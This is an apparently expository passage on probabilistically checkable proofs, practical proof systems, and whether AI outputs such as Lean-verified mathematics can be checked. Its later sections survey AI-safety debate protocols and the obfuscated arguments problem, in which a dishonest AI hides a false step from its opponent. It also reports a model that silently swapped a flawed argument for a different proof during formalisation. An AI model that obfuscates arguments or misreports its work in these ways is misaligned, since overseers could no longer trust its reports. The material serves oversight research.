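The expander determines which variables appear together, but the constraints of the original problem join arbitrary pairs. Bafna and colleagues therefore send values through the graph. The proof records the messages, and a cheating prover may corrupt some of them. To limit the damage, they adapt methods from research on networks with faulty connections. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the edges, the fraction of transfers that fail is at most a constant times ε. A final composition shrinks the alphabet to a constant size.

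The exponent C was enormous at first, a double exponential in a power of 1/ε for an error of ε. In November 2026 Dikstein and colleagues removed one of the two exponentials by proving a better expansion bound and inserting it into the existing analysis. For some absolute constant a > 0, every fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, and all large enough n, the length is now at most

n·(log n)^(exp(O(ε^(−a))))

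with two queries, perfect completeness and an alphabet of at most exp((1/ε)^(O(log(1/ε)))) symbols. If a and the hidden constant were both 1, an error of 10% would give an exponent of about 22,000. For n = 2^20, the factor (log n)^22,000 has more than 28,000 digits. Before the improvement, the exponent itself would have had more than 9,000 digits.

Dikstein and colleagues report a better bound in an unpublished manuscript by Dikstein, Dinur, Max Hopkins and Noah Singer, with an exponent that does not depend on ε for errors down to one over a power of log n.

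### Hiding the witness

A zero-knowledge PCP hides the witness from anyone who makes at most b queries. In 2026, *Zero-Knowledge PCPs of Quasilinear Size via Locally Simulatable Sheaf Codes*, by Gur, Spooner and Zeilberger, achieved a proof length of T + b², up to powers of logarithms. In October of that year, Park and Fan reduced the length to (T + b)·polylog(T + b) for every polynomial b. For T = b = 10^9, ignoring the logarithmic factors, the length falls from about 10^18 to 2·10^9. The proofs are binary, correct ones always pass, and the soundness error is at most 1/2.

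Park and Fan's prover starts from the construction of Ben-Sasson and Sudan. It writes a random polynomial r and the sum g + r in place of the polynomial g that encodes the witness. Either table alone looks random, but reading both at the same point reveals one value of g. In the grids at later levels, reading nearly a whole row can reveal combinations of many values. Park and Fan therefore add fresh masks at every level, and they prove that any k symbols reveal no more than about 2 × 10^26 × k values of g would.

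The dependence on b is close to optimal. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, a proof that hides its witness must be longer than b, because otherwise a verifier could read all of it. Interactive versions with the same length, up to powers of logarithms, had existed since 2016–17 and needed only two rounds of messages between the prover and the verifier.

### What practical systems changed

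None of these PCPs is practical as written. The Pepper project, which built systems for checking outsourced computations, estimated that a server would need "trillions of years" to produce a proof, even with the schemes that are most efficient for large inputs.

Pepper used the quadratic construction, whose tables are exponentially long, but avoided writing the proof down. Any entry of a Hadamard codeword is a sum of message symbols, so the prover can compute just the few entries that the verifier requests. Before the queries, a cryptographic protocol commits the prover to one linear function, so it cannot adapt its answers to the queries. The project put the combined gain from its refinements at 20 orders of magnitude.

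Most later systems write out tables and commit to them by hashing. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte value remains, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier chooses its positions only after receiving this value. For each position, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the verifier can use these to recompute the 32-byte value. In a table with 2^30 entries, a path has 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so the hashes for 128 queries take about 123 kilobytes.

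The hash replaces the PCP's requirement that the whole proof be fixed before the coin tosses. This guarantee is weaker, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two tables with the same hash. In many systems the prover also derives the coins by hashing its own commitment, so no verifier needs to be present. A cheating prover can then try different tables until it gets coins for which the checks pass. With an error of 1%, this would take only about a hundred attempts, so designers aim for errors around 2^−128.

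Interaction shortens the proof the most. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover writes a long table, the verifier responds with random numbers, the prover writes another table that depends on them, and so on. The verifier reads only a few positions in each table. In the algebraic example, the 2^216 bits of sum-check replies shrink to 474 field elements, or 5,688 bits, because the prover replies only to the random numbers the verifier picks rather than to every possible choice.

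The same idea shortens the low-degree test for Reed–Solomon codes. In the FRI protocol, the prover splits a polynomial into its even and odd parts, f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²). The verifier sends a random number r, and the prover writes a table of the values of g + r·h. This polynomial has half the degree of f, and its table has half as many entries. Twenty rounds reduce a degree of about a million to a constant, and all the tables together are at most twice as long as the first.

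To check a round, the verifier reads f at x and −x. Take f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³, so that g(y) = 1 + 3y and h(y) = 2 + 4y. At x = 2 the two values are 49 and −23. Half their sum is 13, which is g(4), and their difference divided by 2x is 18, which is h(4). For r = 5 the next table must contain 13 + 5 × 18 = 103 at y = 4, which is the value of g + 5h = 11 + 23y at that point.

These changes have made proofs practical for some large computations. In 2025 researchers made prover time proportional to the size of the computation, with about λ queries for an error of 2^−λ, which is optimal up to a constant. Proofs have also been tested on Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants otherwise check each block by re-running its transactions. The Ethereum Foundation reported in December 2025 that provers could prove 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on its target hardware, a set of machines costing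 up to about $100,000. An ordinary computer can re-run such a block in less than a second, so proving a computation still takes far more computing resources than running it, and is worthwhile only when many others would have to repeat the work.

### The conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

The number of positions an FRI verifier must read depends on whether, when f is far from every codeword, the combination g + r·h is also far for nearly every r. A proximity gap up to distance δ means that for any two tables, either all such combinations are within δ of the code or almost none are. With such a gap, if a table is farther than δ from the code, the verifier rejects it with probability about δ each time it follows one random position through all the rounds.

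Let ρ be the rate of the code, so the first table is 1/ρ times as long as the message. In 2023 Ben-Sasson and four colleagues published a proof of the gap for distances up to 1 − √ρ. They conjectured that it extends up to 1 − ρ, the largest meaningful distance. A false table passes one run with probability √ρ at the proven limit and ρ at the conjectured limit, so the conjecture would halve the number of runs needed, whatever the rate. The accompanying table gives the number of runs for an error of 2^−128, ignoring smaller terms.

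| Table length relative to the message | Runs with the proved gap | Runs with the conjectured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 64 |
| 16 | 64 | 32 |

Length trades against queries here as well, since a table eight times as long needs a quarter of the runs.

Many deployed systems took their parameters from the conjecture. In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart refuted it in its full form. They also showed that a sufficiently strong gap would imply that every string has few codewords near it, which is false for distances close to 1 − ρ. They proposed a modified conjecture with a somewhat smaller maximum distance. The refutation removes the justification for the last column of the table, though it doesn't show how a cheating prover could pass the checks.

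Work on the remaining range continues. *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026) improves the known gaps for Reed–Solomon codes whose evaluation points are random. FRI cannot use random points, because halving the table requires −x to be an evaluation point whenever x is. Without waiting for an answer, the Ethereum Foundation asked the teams building its provers to reach 128 bits of security without unproved conjectures by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes.

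## Which AI outputs can be put into a checkable format

Ethereum's rules define which blocks are valid, so it is clear what a proof about a block must show. Much of what AI systems produce has no such rules. A model may return a theorem, a program, a timetable, a summary of forty papers or an assurance that another model is safe, and some of these have no precise definition of correctness for a verifier to check them against.

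### Five questions

Anyone who wants to demand checkable outputs from an AI can work through these questions:

1. Can someone state the claim formally, so that a program could tell a valid certificate from an invalid one? A certificate here is anything that makes a claim easy to check, such as a witness or a formal proof.
2. Does the claim, if true, have a certificate of manageable length?
3. Can the AI produce it? The PCP theorem does not help with this.
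4. Would reading the whole certificate cost the checker too much? If not, a format for spot-checking adds expense and little else.
5. Who confirms that the formal statement means what the user intended?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", the claim is ruled out, although a narrower claim may still pass. The last question needs an answer before the AI starts looking for a proof, because an AI that chooses both the formal statement and the proof can choose a statement that is easier to prove. A verifier that reads only formal objects cannot detect the switch.

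The table gives one checkable claim for each of five outputs.

| Output | Checkable claim | Certificate | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The formal statement is true | Formal proof | It is the intended theorem |
| Program | It meets its specification on every input | Formal proof | The specification covers everything the user wants |
| Timetable | It obeys the listed rules | The timetable itself | The list of rules is complete |
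| Literature summary | Every quotation appears in its source | The location of each quotation | The sources support the conclusions, and no important one is missing |
| Safety claim | A program never takes certain defined actions | Formal proof | The definition covers the harmful actions |

Theorems are the easiest case. Lean can express most mathematical statements, and current models can write very long formal proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, put Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines, which a computer can read in full but no person will.

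The hard part of making a program checkable is often writing its specification. If we require only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. We also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake, a formula that is too strict. The program should return the last position at which a list goes down, or −1 if it never does. The formula requires the answer to be the last descending position, so it rejects −1, the correct answer for a list that only rises.

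A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of the operating system seL4, which people verified with "gargantuan effort". Models that can write millions of lines of Lean should make this much less work.

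How easily a hospital rota produced by an AI can be checked depends on what the AI claims about it. If the AI claims that the rota obeys every rule, a short program can check each rule almost instantly. A claim that no better rota exists is much harder to certify. Some optimisation problems do have a short proof that a solution is the best possible. For example, four jobs of five hours each cannot finish on three machines in less than ten hours, because two of the jobs must share a machine. But if every claim of this kind had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most researchers doubt that.

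Without a short argument, the certificate may have to cover a huge number of cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a colouring problem about Pythagorean triples with a computer proof of about 200 terabytes. Reading that much from a disk at 500 megabytes a second takes more than four and a half days. For a proof this long, the answer to the fourth question could be yes. As with Ethereum blocks, though, converting the proof into a PCP would make sense only if many people wanted to check the result.

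Most of a literature summary can't be put into a checkable format, because a conclusion like "the evidence favours early treatment" has no accepted formal version. The AI can still attach the location of every quotation and the arithmetic behind every average. A program could then catch an invented quotation, but it would not notice if the summary quoted a study accurately and misread its findings.

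The claim "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" also can't be stated formally, because nobody has a formal definition of helping. A narrower claim that can be is "This program never writes to a file outside its own folder", which is useful to know about a program that an AI runs or writes. But it doesn't imply the broader claim, and proving it under a heading about general safety could easily mislead readers.

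### When a PCP adds something to a proof assistant

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that tests every step against fixed logical rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that because the kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, users don't need to trust the model that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another formal language, MetaMath, that has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

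A PCP would add little to most Lean proofs, because finding a proof takes much more work than reading it. Lean's kernel also never accepts a false step, barring bugs in the software or hardware, whereas a PCP verifier accepts a false claim with some small probability. When a Lean proof fails, the user can find out where, but a PCP verifier may reject a proof without showing where the error is.

The PCP is useful when the checker cannot read the proof or must not see it. A small device might lack the memory for a 13-million-line proof, or thousands of computers might otherwise have to repeat the same check. A company may also want to convince customers that its program meets a specification without showing them the formal proof, which would reveal how the program works.

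In 2024, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, a system for cases where the proof must stay secret. It takes a Lean proof and produces a short cryptographic proof that a valid Lean proof of the theorem exists, while revealing almost nothing else about it. With a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, it could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. The verifier learns only that the formal statement is true. If that statement mistranslates what the customer wanted, checking either the short proof or the original Lean proof won't reveal the error.

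Another approach is to train a model to supply the certificate along with its answer. Accuracy is an average, so a user who knows that a model is right 99% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train a model to convince a fixed verifier of each answer through an interactive proof. The model can learn from conversations that the verifier accepted, or from rewards for convincing the verifier.

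One test case was computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the numbers are 252 and 198, the model can answer 18 and add the certificate 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can exceed 18. If the model answered 9, it could not produce a matching equation, because every sum of integer multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

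Training only makes the model likely to give a correct answer and a valid proof on typical inputs, but the verifier protects against wrong answers on every input and from every model, including one that was not trained honestly. A user can discard any answer that comes without a valid proof. Somebody has to design a proof system for the question first, however, so the method does not by itself make a literature summary checkable.

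### OpenAI's release of October 2026

The largest trial so far of checkable AI output was in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model produced a Lean certificate for each. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one file lists twelve main statements, where to find each in the Lean code, and which axioms it uses. A mathematician who wants to check the translation into Lean can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

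The October release was much larger and less complete. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after giving its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

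About 42% of OpenAI's results had Lean proofs, or 300 main results among the 719 manuscripts that remained after the first withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more formalisations as the company obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* records the company's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

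On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, and they point out that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if anyone had formalised it.

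Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* noted on 9 October that the share with Lean proofs was still rising. Fortnow's 21 October post on the blog Computational Complexity gave the number of papers as 712.

Experts also criticised the formalised part. A handful of the Lean statements had technical faults, which were easy to fix. More seriously, Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that some formalisations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. So in the first days, the fifth question on the list was still open even for results with a complete Lean proof.

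The work needed to check that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean varies widely. One of the most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for it to mean something else. Someone who knows the subject can check those nine lines in a few minutes, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

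Papers without a formal proof were sometimes impossible to judge. Mihalis Dafermos, a specialist in the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because they were too vague to count as proofs. An algebraic topologist complained that mathematicians now had either to check everything or to concede that all the conjectures had been proved. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, had no doubt that the release included major advances. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data for now.

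This seems about right for the papers that had no Lean proof in October, but it's too pessimistic for a result like the one on the zeta function, where a short statement and a machine-checked proof leave very little to doubt.

### Old theorems with known statements

Two other formalisations from autumn 2026 had an advantage over the October release because mathematicians had long agreed on what the theorems were. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of the company's agents under one researcher wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages, and formalising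 it exposed errors, most of them minor.

Some of these theorems have statements that are easier to check than others. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A reader only needs to confirm that the Lean version of this statement has the right exponents and excludes zero, regardless of what the other 13 million lines contain.

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the classification is a complete list of them. In its usual form, the list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. A mistake in the definition of any entry would change the theorem, so a reader has to check the theorem's statement and every definition it uses that isn't already in a trusted library. The length of the proof is therefore a poor guide to how much a person has to read.

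### Translation as the weak point

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a Lean proof can give false confidence in the written argument it accompanies. They are mainly concerned with autoformalisation, where an AI translates mathematical prose into a formal language. The AI typically revises its translation until Lean accepts it. This procedure tests whether the final proof is valid, but not whether it follows the original.

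A Lean proof can be valid even when the argument it was meant to verify is wrong. For example, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the same argument in Lean, the model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

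Similar mismatches occur on a larger scale between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version is weaker, because its proof sums a different series and so needs m + 5. The paper and the Lean code also bound the effect of pressure with different formulas, derived by different arguments.

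Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. These mismatches don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a mathematician who learns the method from the paper or reuses one of its intermediate estimates, since Lean may have checked only a weaker version of that estimate.

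A mismatch in the statement is worse, because then even the final result may not be what the user asked for. Bastounis and colleagues construct an example in which an author defines k as the smallest non-negative integer n for which x + y = n has no solution in non-negative integers x and y. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The author then sets r = 1/(k + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In Lean, the standard function for the smallest element of a set of non-negative integers returns 0 when the set is empty. A natural translation therefore makes k equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though k and r are undefined in the original text.

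A further proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of this type, whether the number it defines exists, even if the algorithm can consult an oracle for the halting problem (the question of whether a given program ever stops). A stronger version of the result is that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem.

The theorem rules out only a translator that always decides correctly whether to translate or refuse. A translator could still require a proof that every defined object exists, and refuse when it doesn't get one. It would reject some good texts, but it would not silently replace a missing number with 0. A specialist can also still read the nine-line statement about the zeta function and see that it is right.

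Using a second AI to judge the translation is riskier. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations. Every declaration had passed Lean's kernel, but the checks on whether the translations were faithful relied mainly on other AIs. Lean users soon found serious faults. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of one book's target statements, but a reviewer, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find a single accurate one.

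Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the problem won't disappear. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* treats an informal request as the set of behaviours the user has in mind. Only the user knows this set, so no program can confirm that a formula matches it. But an AI can make the comparison easier, for example by showing the user a few inputs on which two plausible readings would give different answers.

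### Proposals to require proofs from AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make proofs a condition for running powerful AI. Because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, they argue, people can check its proofs without trusting it. They propose hardware that runs only code carrying a proof that it meets the required specification. Similar checks would control physical devices, so that a machine that makes DNA, for instance, would not run without a proof that the requested sequence is safe. In their plan, an opaque neural network could discover an algorithm, but the code that finally runs generally would not be one.

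Their plan has four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, generate the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, but predicted that AI would soon get much better at proofs. Progress since then has supported that prediction. Writing the specification, which they want to leave to humans with AI assistance, now looks like the main obstacle.

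Part of the translation objection doesn't affect this plan. If a machine-checked proof shows that some code meets a safety specification, it doesn't matter whether the proof resembles an argument in English. The objection about statements does apply. Tegmark and Omohundro reply, in effect, that one should begin with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That guarantee would be valuable, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the specification can hold even when an intruder gets in.

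The DNA machine is harder still, because a proof that a sequence is "safe for humans" needs a formal definition of safety and a formal model of how the sequence behaves in a body. The proof applies only to the model, so experiments must test whether the model matches biology. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, but it may still do something harmful that the specification doesn't forbid or that the model of the world omits.

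A narrower proposal avoids some of these difficulties by having an authority set the rules in advance. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) describe "proof-carrying output" in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. The AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a published rule. They have built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving vehicles and recommendations. For a tax return, the authority publishes a formal version of the rules, and the proof shows that the amount follows from the signed inputs.

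Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer and the proof, and opens it only in an audit. The user therefore cannot swap in a different proof later. Avni and colleagues do not cover whether the inputs are genuine, whether the published rule is the right one, or anything the AI writes in free-form prose.

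## Why informal arguments carry no such guarantee

Most of what AI systems write for people is free-form prose, such as legal memos, medical advice and reports on whether another system is safe. Suppose one of these contains a 200-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step, and one step is wrong. A reader who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance.

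Sampling a few bits of a raw witness can also miss an error confined to one place, and real errors are often like this. OpenAI's three withdrawals in October 2026 all came from one wrong sign.

A PCP spreads every error over the whole proof. An AI could easily put its prose into an error-correcting code, so that changing one letter would change most of the codeword, but this would protect only the text and not detect flaws in the reasoning. A bad argument also has a valid codeword, which would pass the linearity and low-degree tests every time. A PCP verifier also tests the encoded witness against constraints that come from fixed rules about which steps are valid.

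Informal arguments have no fixed rules like those of the Cook–Levin grid, where each cell depends on only a few cells above it. A step in an essay can depend on anything earlier in the text and on background that the author never states. For example, a 200-step report on a drug trial might define "patients" in step 20 as people who finished the treatment, then in step 150 apply a result about patients to everyone who started it. Each step looks fine alone, so a reader has to see both to notice the error, and ten steps chosen at random include both with a probability of about 0.2%. Readers may also disagree about whether an "it follows that" covers one step or five, so there may be no agreed list of steps to sample from.

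We could try to supply the missing rule by appointing an expert and counting a step as valid if the expert accepts it after reading the text so far. If the expert is consistent, this is a definite criterion. It still does not give us a PCP, because the constructions require a description of how the expert decides.

### Why the theorem fails with a black box

The algebraic construction can turn a clause into a polynomial because we have an exact description of when the clause holds. Nobody has such a description of an expert's judgement. Complexity theorists model this situation with an oracle, a black box that both the prover and the verifier can consult. It answers each question in one step without showing how it reaches the answer.

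Let A be an oracle that returns 0 or 1 for every string of bits. Consider the claim that A(x) = 1 for some n-bit string x. An ordinary witness for this claim is x itself, which a verifier can check with one query to A. Now take any PCP verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins, reads q bits of the proof and makes at most n^k queries to A.

1. Suppose first that A answers 0 to every n-bit string. The claim is false, so the verifier must reject every proof with probability at least 1/2.
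2. The coins and the q bits it reads determine everything the verifier does. Over all possible proofs, it therefore has at most n^c·2^q different runs, which together ask A about at most n^(c+k)·2^q strings.
3. For large n this is far less than 2^n. Choose an x that no run asks about, and change A(x) to 1.
4. The claim is now true, so some proof should always pass. But every run goes exactly as before, so the verifier still rejects every proof at least half the time.

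For n = 100, a verifier that has a million possible coin outcomes, reads ten proof bits and makes 10,000 oracle queries per run can query about 10^13 strings across all possible runs. There are about 10^30 strings of length 100, so it misses almost all of them. To build one oracle that defeats every verifier, we go through the verifiers one by one and use a new, much larger n for each.

Lance Fortnow published this observation in 1994, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, along with a stronger result: the theorem still fails when the verifier can use polynomially many coins and read n^k proof bits, for any fixed k. The claim is now about strings of length n^(2k). To ask A about such a string x, the verifier has to write out all of x, and n^k proof bits are too few to specify it. With n = 20 and k = 1, the verifier would have to find a string of 400 bits after reading about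 20. An ordinary PCP verifier never has to write out the witness, because it can check relations between a few encoded bits.

### What the oracle results cover

In 1986, Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle that limits interactive proofs, and they published the result in 1988. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that interactive proofs lose much of their power for almost every oracle, even with several provers. One example is the question of whether an oracle A outputs 1 on an odd number of n-bit strings. Changing A's output on one of these strings reverses the correct answer, but the verifier will hardly ever ask about that string.

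Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, extended the failure to every PCP that would meaningfully reduce how much the verifier reads. An ordinary verifier can check some claims in t steps, given a witness and access to a random oracle, but no PCP verifier can check them by reading a number of proof bits that grows more slowly than t, even if its running time is any polynomial in t. The same is true when the oracle is a random polynomial of low degree, although PCPs are usually built from such polynomials. Cryptography does not help either. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, rule out short proofs about a random oracle even if the prover and verifier can interact and the cheating prover has limited computing power.

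Engineers encounter this limit when they prove statements about computations that use hash functions. They write the hash function's circuit into the constraints, and they have designed special hash functions with small circuits to reduce the work. Chiesa and Liu regard their theorems as strong evidence that this work is unavoidable.

Nobody can write down a human expert's judgment as a circuit, but an AI judge's weights and code define a computation that can be written as one. In principle, a prover could show that a particular model outputs "valid" for a particular text. This would establish only the model's output, which may be wrong and which anyone with access to the model could get by running it.

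Researchers have disagreed about which part of the PCP theorem fails when oracles are added. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani pointed to local checkability, the property that lets a verifier check the Cook–Levin grid a few cells at a time. A checker that works with only about log n bits cannot write down a long question for the oracle. Fortnow thought this restriction was unfair. If the checker may point to a passage in the proof and ask the oracle about the string written there, local checkability works with every oracle. Fortnow blamed the algebra, and showed that interactive proofs regain their full power with oracles that also answer questions about polynomial extensions of themselves.

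Jutla, Patthak and Rudra later noted in *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* that even the PCP theorem holds with one version of these pointers. In the search example, the proof could be x, and the verifier would point to it. They consider this version too permissive and propose a stricter one. With a human judge, the permissive version would also leave out the real work, because someone has to read the passage that the verifier points to.

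The theorems exclude methods that would work for any black box, or for a random one. They don't prove that human judgement defeats every PCP, because people are much more predictable than random functions. Chiesa and Liu suggest that if a verifier could learn an oracle from a few questions, it could replace the oracle with a program and use an ordinary PCP. So how serious the obstacle is depends on how well a program can predict what people would accept.

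### Debate with human judgement as the oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) applies the oracle model to AI oversight. It treats a task as a set of instructions, some of which require human judgement (for example, "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws"). Because the PCP theorem fails in this setting, the paper adds a second AI that argues against the first.

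In the simplest version, the first AI writes out every step of its work. The second AI names one step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, asking a human if necessary. If the work has 200 steps and one is bad, an honest second AI finds it and the human judges only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work.

This does not contradict the oracle argument. In the search example, the first AI would have to write out x, and the verifier would read all of it before asking about it. The protocol therefore needs fewer judgements, but the verifier still has to read the disputed step. The opponent also goes through the entire work, which a PCP would not require anyone to do.

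Human judgements vary, so a second version lets the oracle answer at random, like a person drawn from a population. The first AI might predict that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. If the opponent disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the prediction. This works only if small errors in the predictions have little effect on the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a task K-Lipschitz if shifting every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The number of human answers the verifier needs grows as K².

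An argument that needs every step to hold does badly on this measure. Suppose people always accept each of the 200 steps. If the probability of acceptance drops to 99.9% for each step, the chance that all 200 pass drops to about 82%, so K is at least 181. K² is then far more than the 200 judgements needed to check every step. Requiring only a majority of 25 people to accept each step makes the result much less sensitive and brings K below 4 in this example.

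The constants are also very large. With the numbers in the printed protocol, the verifier collects about 20 million human answers on the disputed step even when K = 1, and the better side then wins only three times in five. The Lean version of the proof has different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that the first AI must be able to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check, and that the analysis does not cover judges who are simply wrong about some questions.

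### Arguments that are too delicate

Earlier debate protocols avoided writing everything out by letting an AI break a claim into smaller claims, then break down one of those, and so on. Experiments in 2020 exposed a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest AI can divide an easy question into claims so hard that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that one exists.

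*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover breaks the claim into parts, and the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the argument is so obscure that neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot reliably find a probability to attack, and the estimator wins. The estimator needs about as much computing power as the prover.

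The protocol can reject a correct argument if the honest prover has no stable way of dividing the claim. A division is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. If an estimator gives each of 200 necessary steps a probability of 99%, and errors are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of only about 13%. A dozen tests of a program, none of them decisive alone, can be more stable than one long chain of reasoning. The protocol still protects against false arguments when the division is unstable.

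An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees. The protocol is optimal for each individual problem, so improving on it would require further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

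All these theorems need a reliable judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory of debate defines what is correct by human judgements. The paper's own model allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check. Its guarantee therefore depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly, and each application has to supply both rates.

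### How often people and models find errors

Planting errors in papers sent to medical journal reviewers gives a rough test of how well people check informal arguments. In a trial that Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008, 607 reviewers for the BMJ received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made little difference. They had the whole of each paper, so the low figures cannot come from sampling too few steps.

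ProcessBench, which researchers at Alibaba released in December 2024, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Human experts marked the errors in its 3,400 solutions, most of which are to competition problems. The score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model cannot do well by rejecting everything. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 62 out of 100 and its reasoning model o1-mini about 88. Current models are far stronger than either. Experts agree more about what counts as an error in mathematics than in other kinds of prose, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find errors in arguments about law or policy.

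If a checker notices only 30% of the errors in the steps they read, they will find the bad step in the 200-step argument 1.5% of the time by reading ten random steps. Even if they read all 200, they will find it only 30% of the time.

### Learned verifiers

No known circuit computes human judgement, so one response is to train a model to imitate it. Learned verifiers that check reasoning step by step have worked well in practice and contributed to gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The theory explains what kind of guarantee they can offer.

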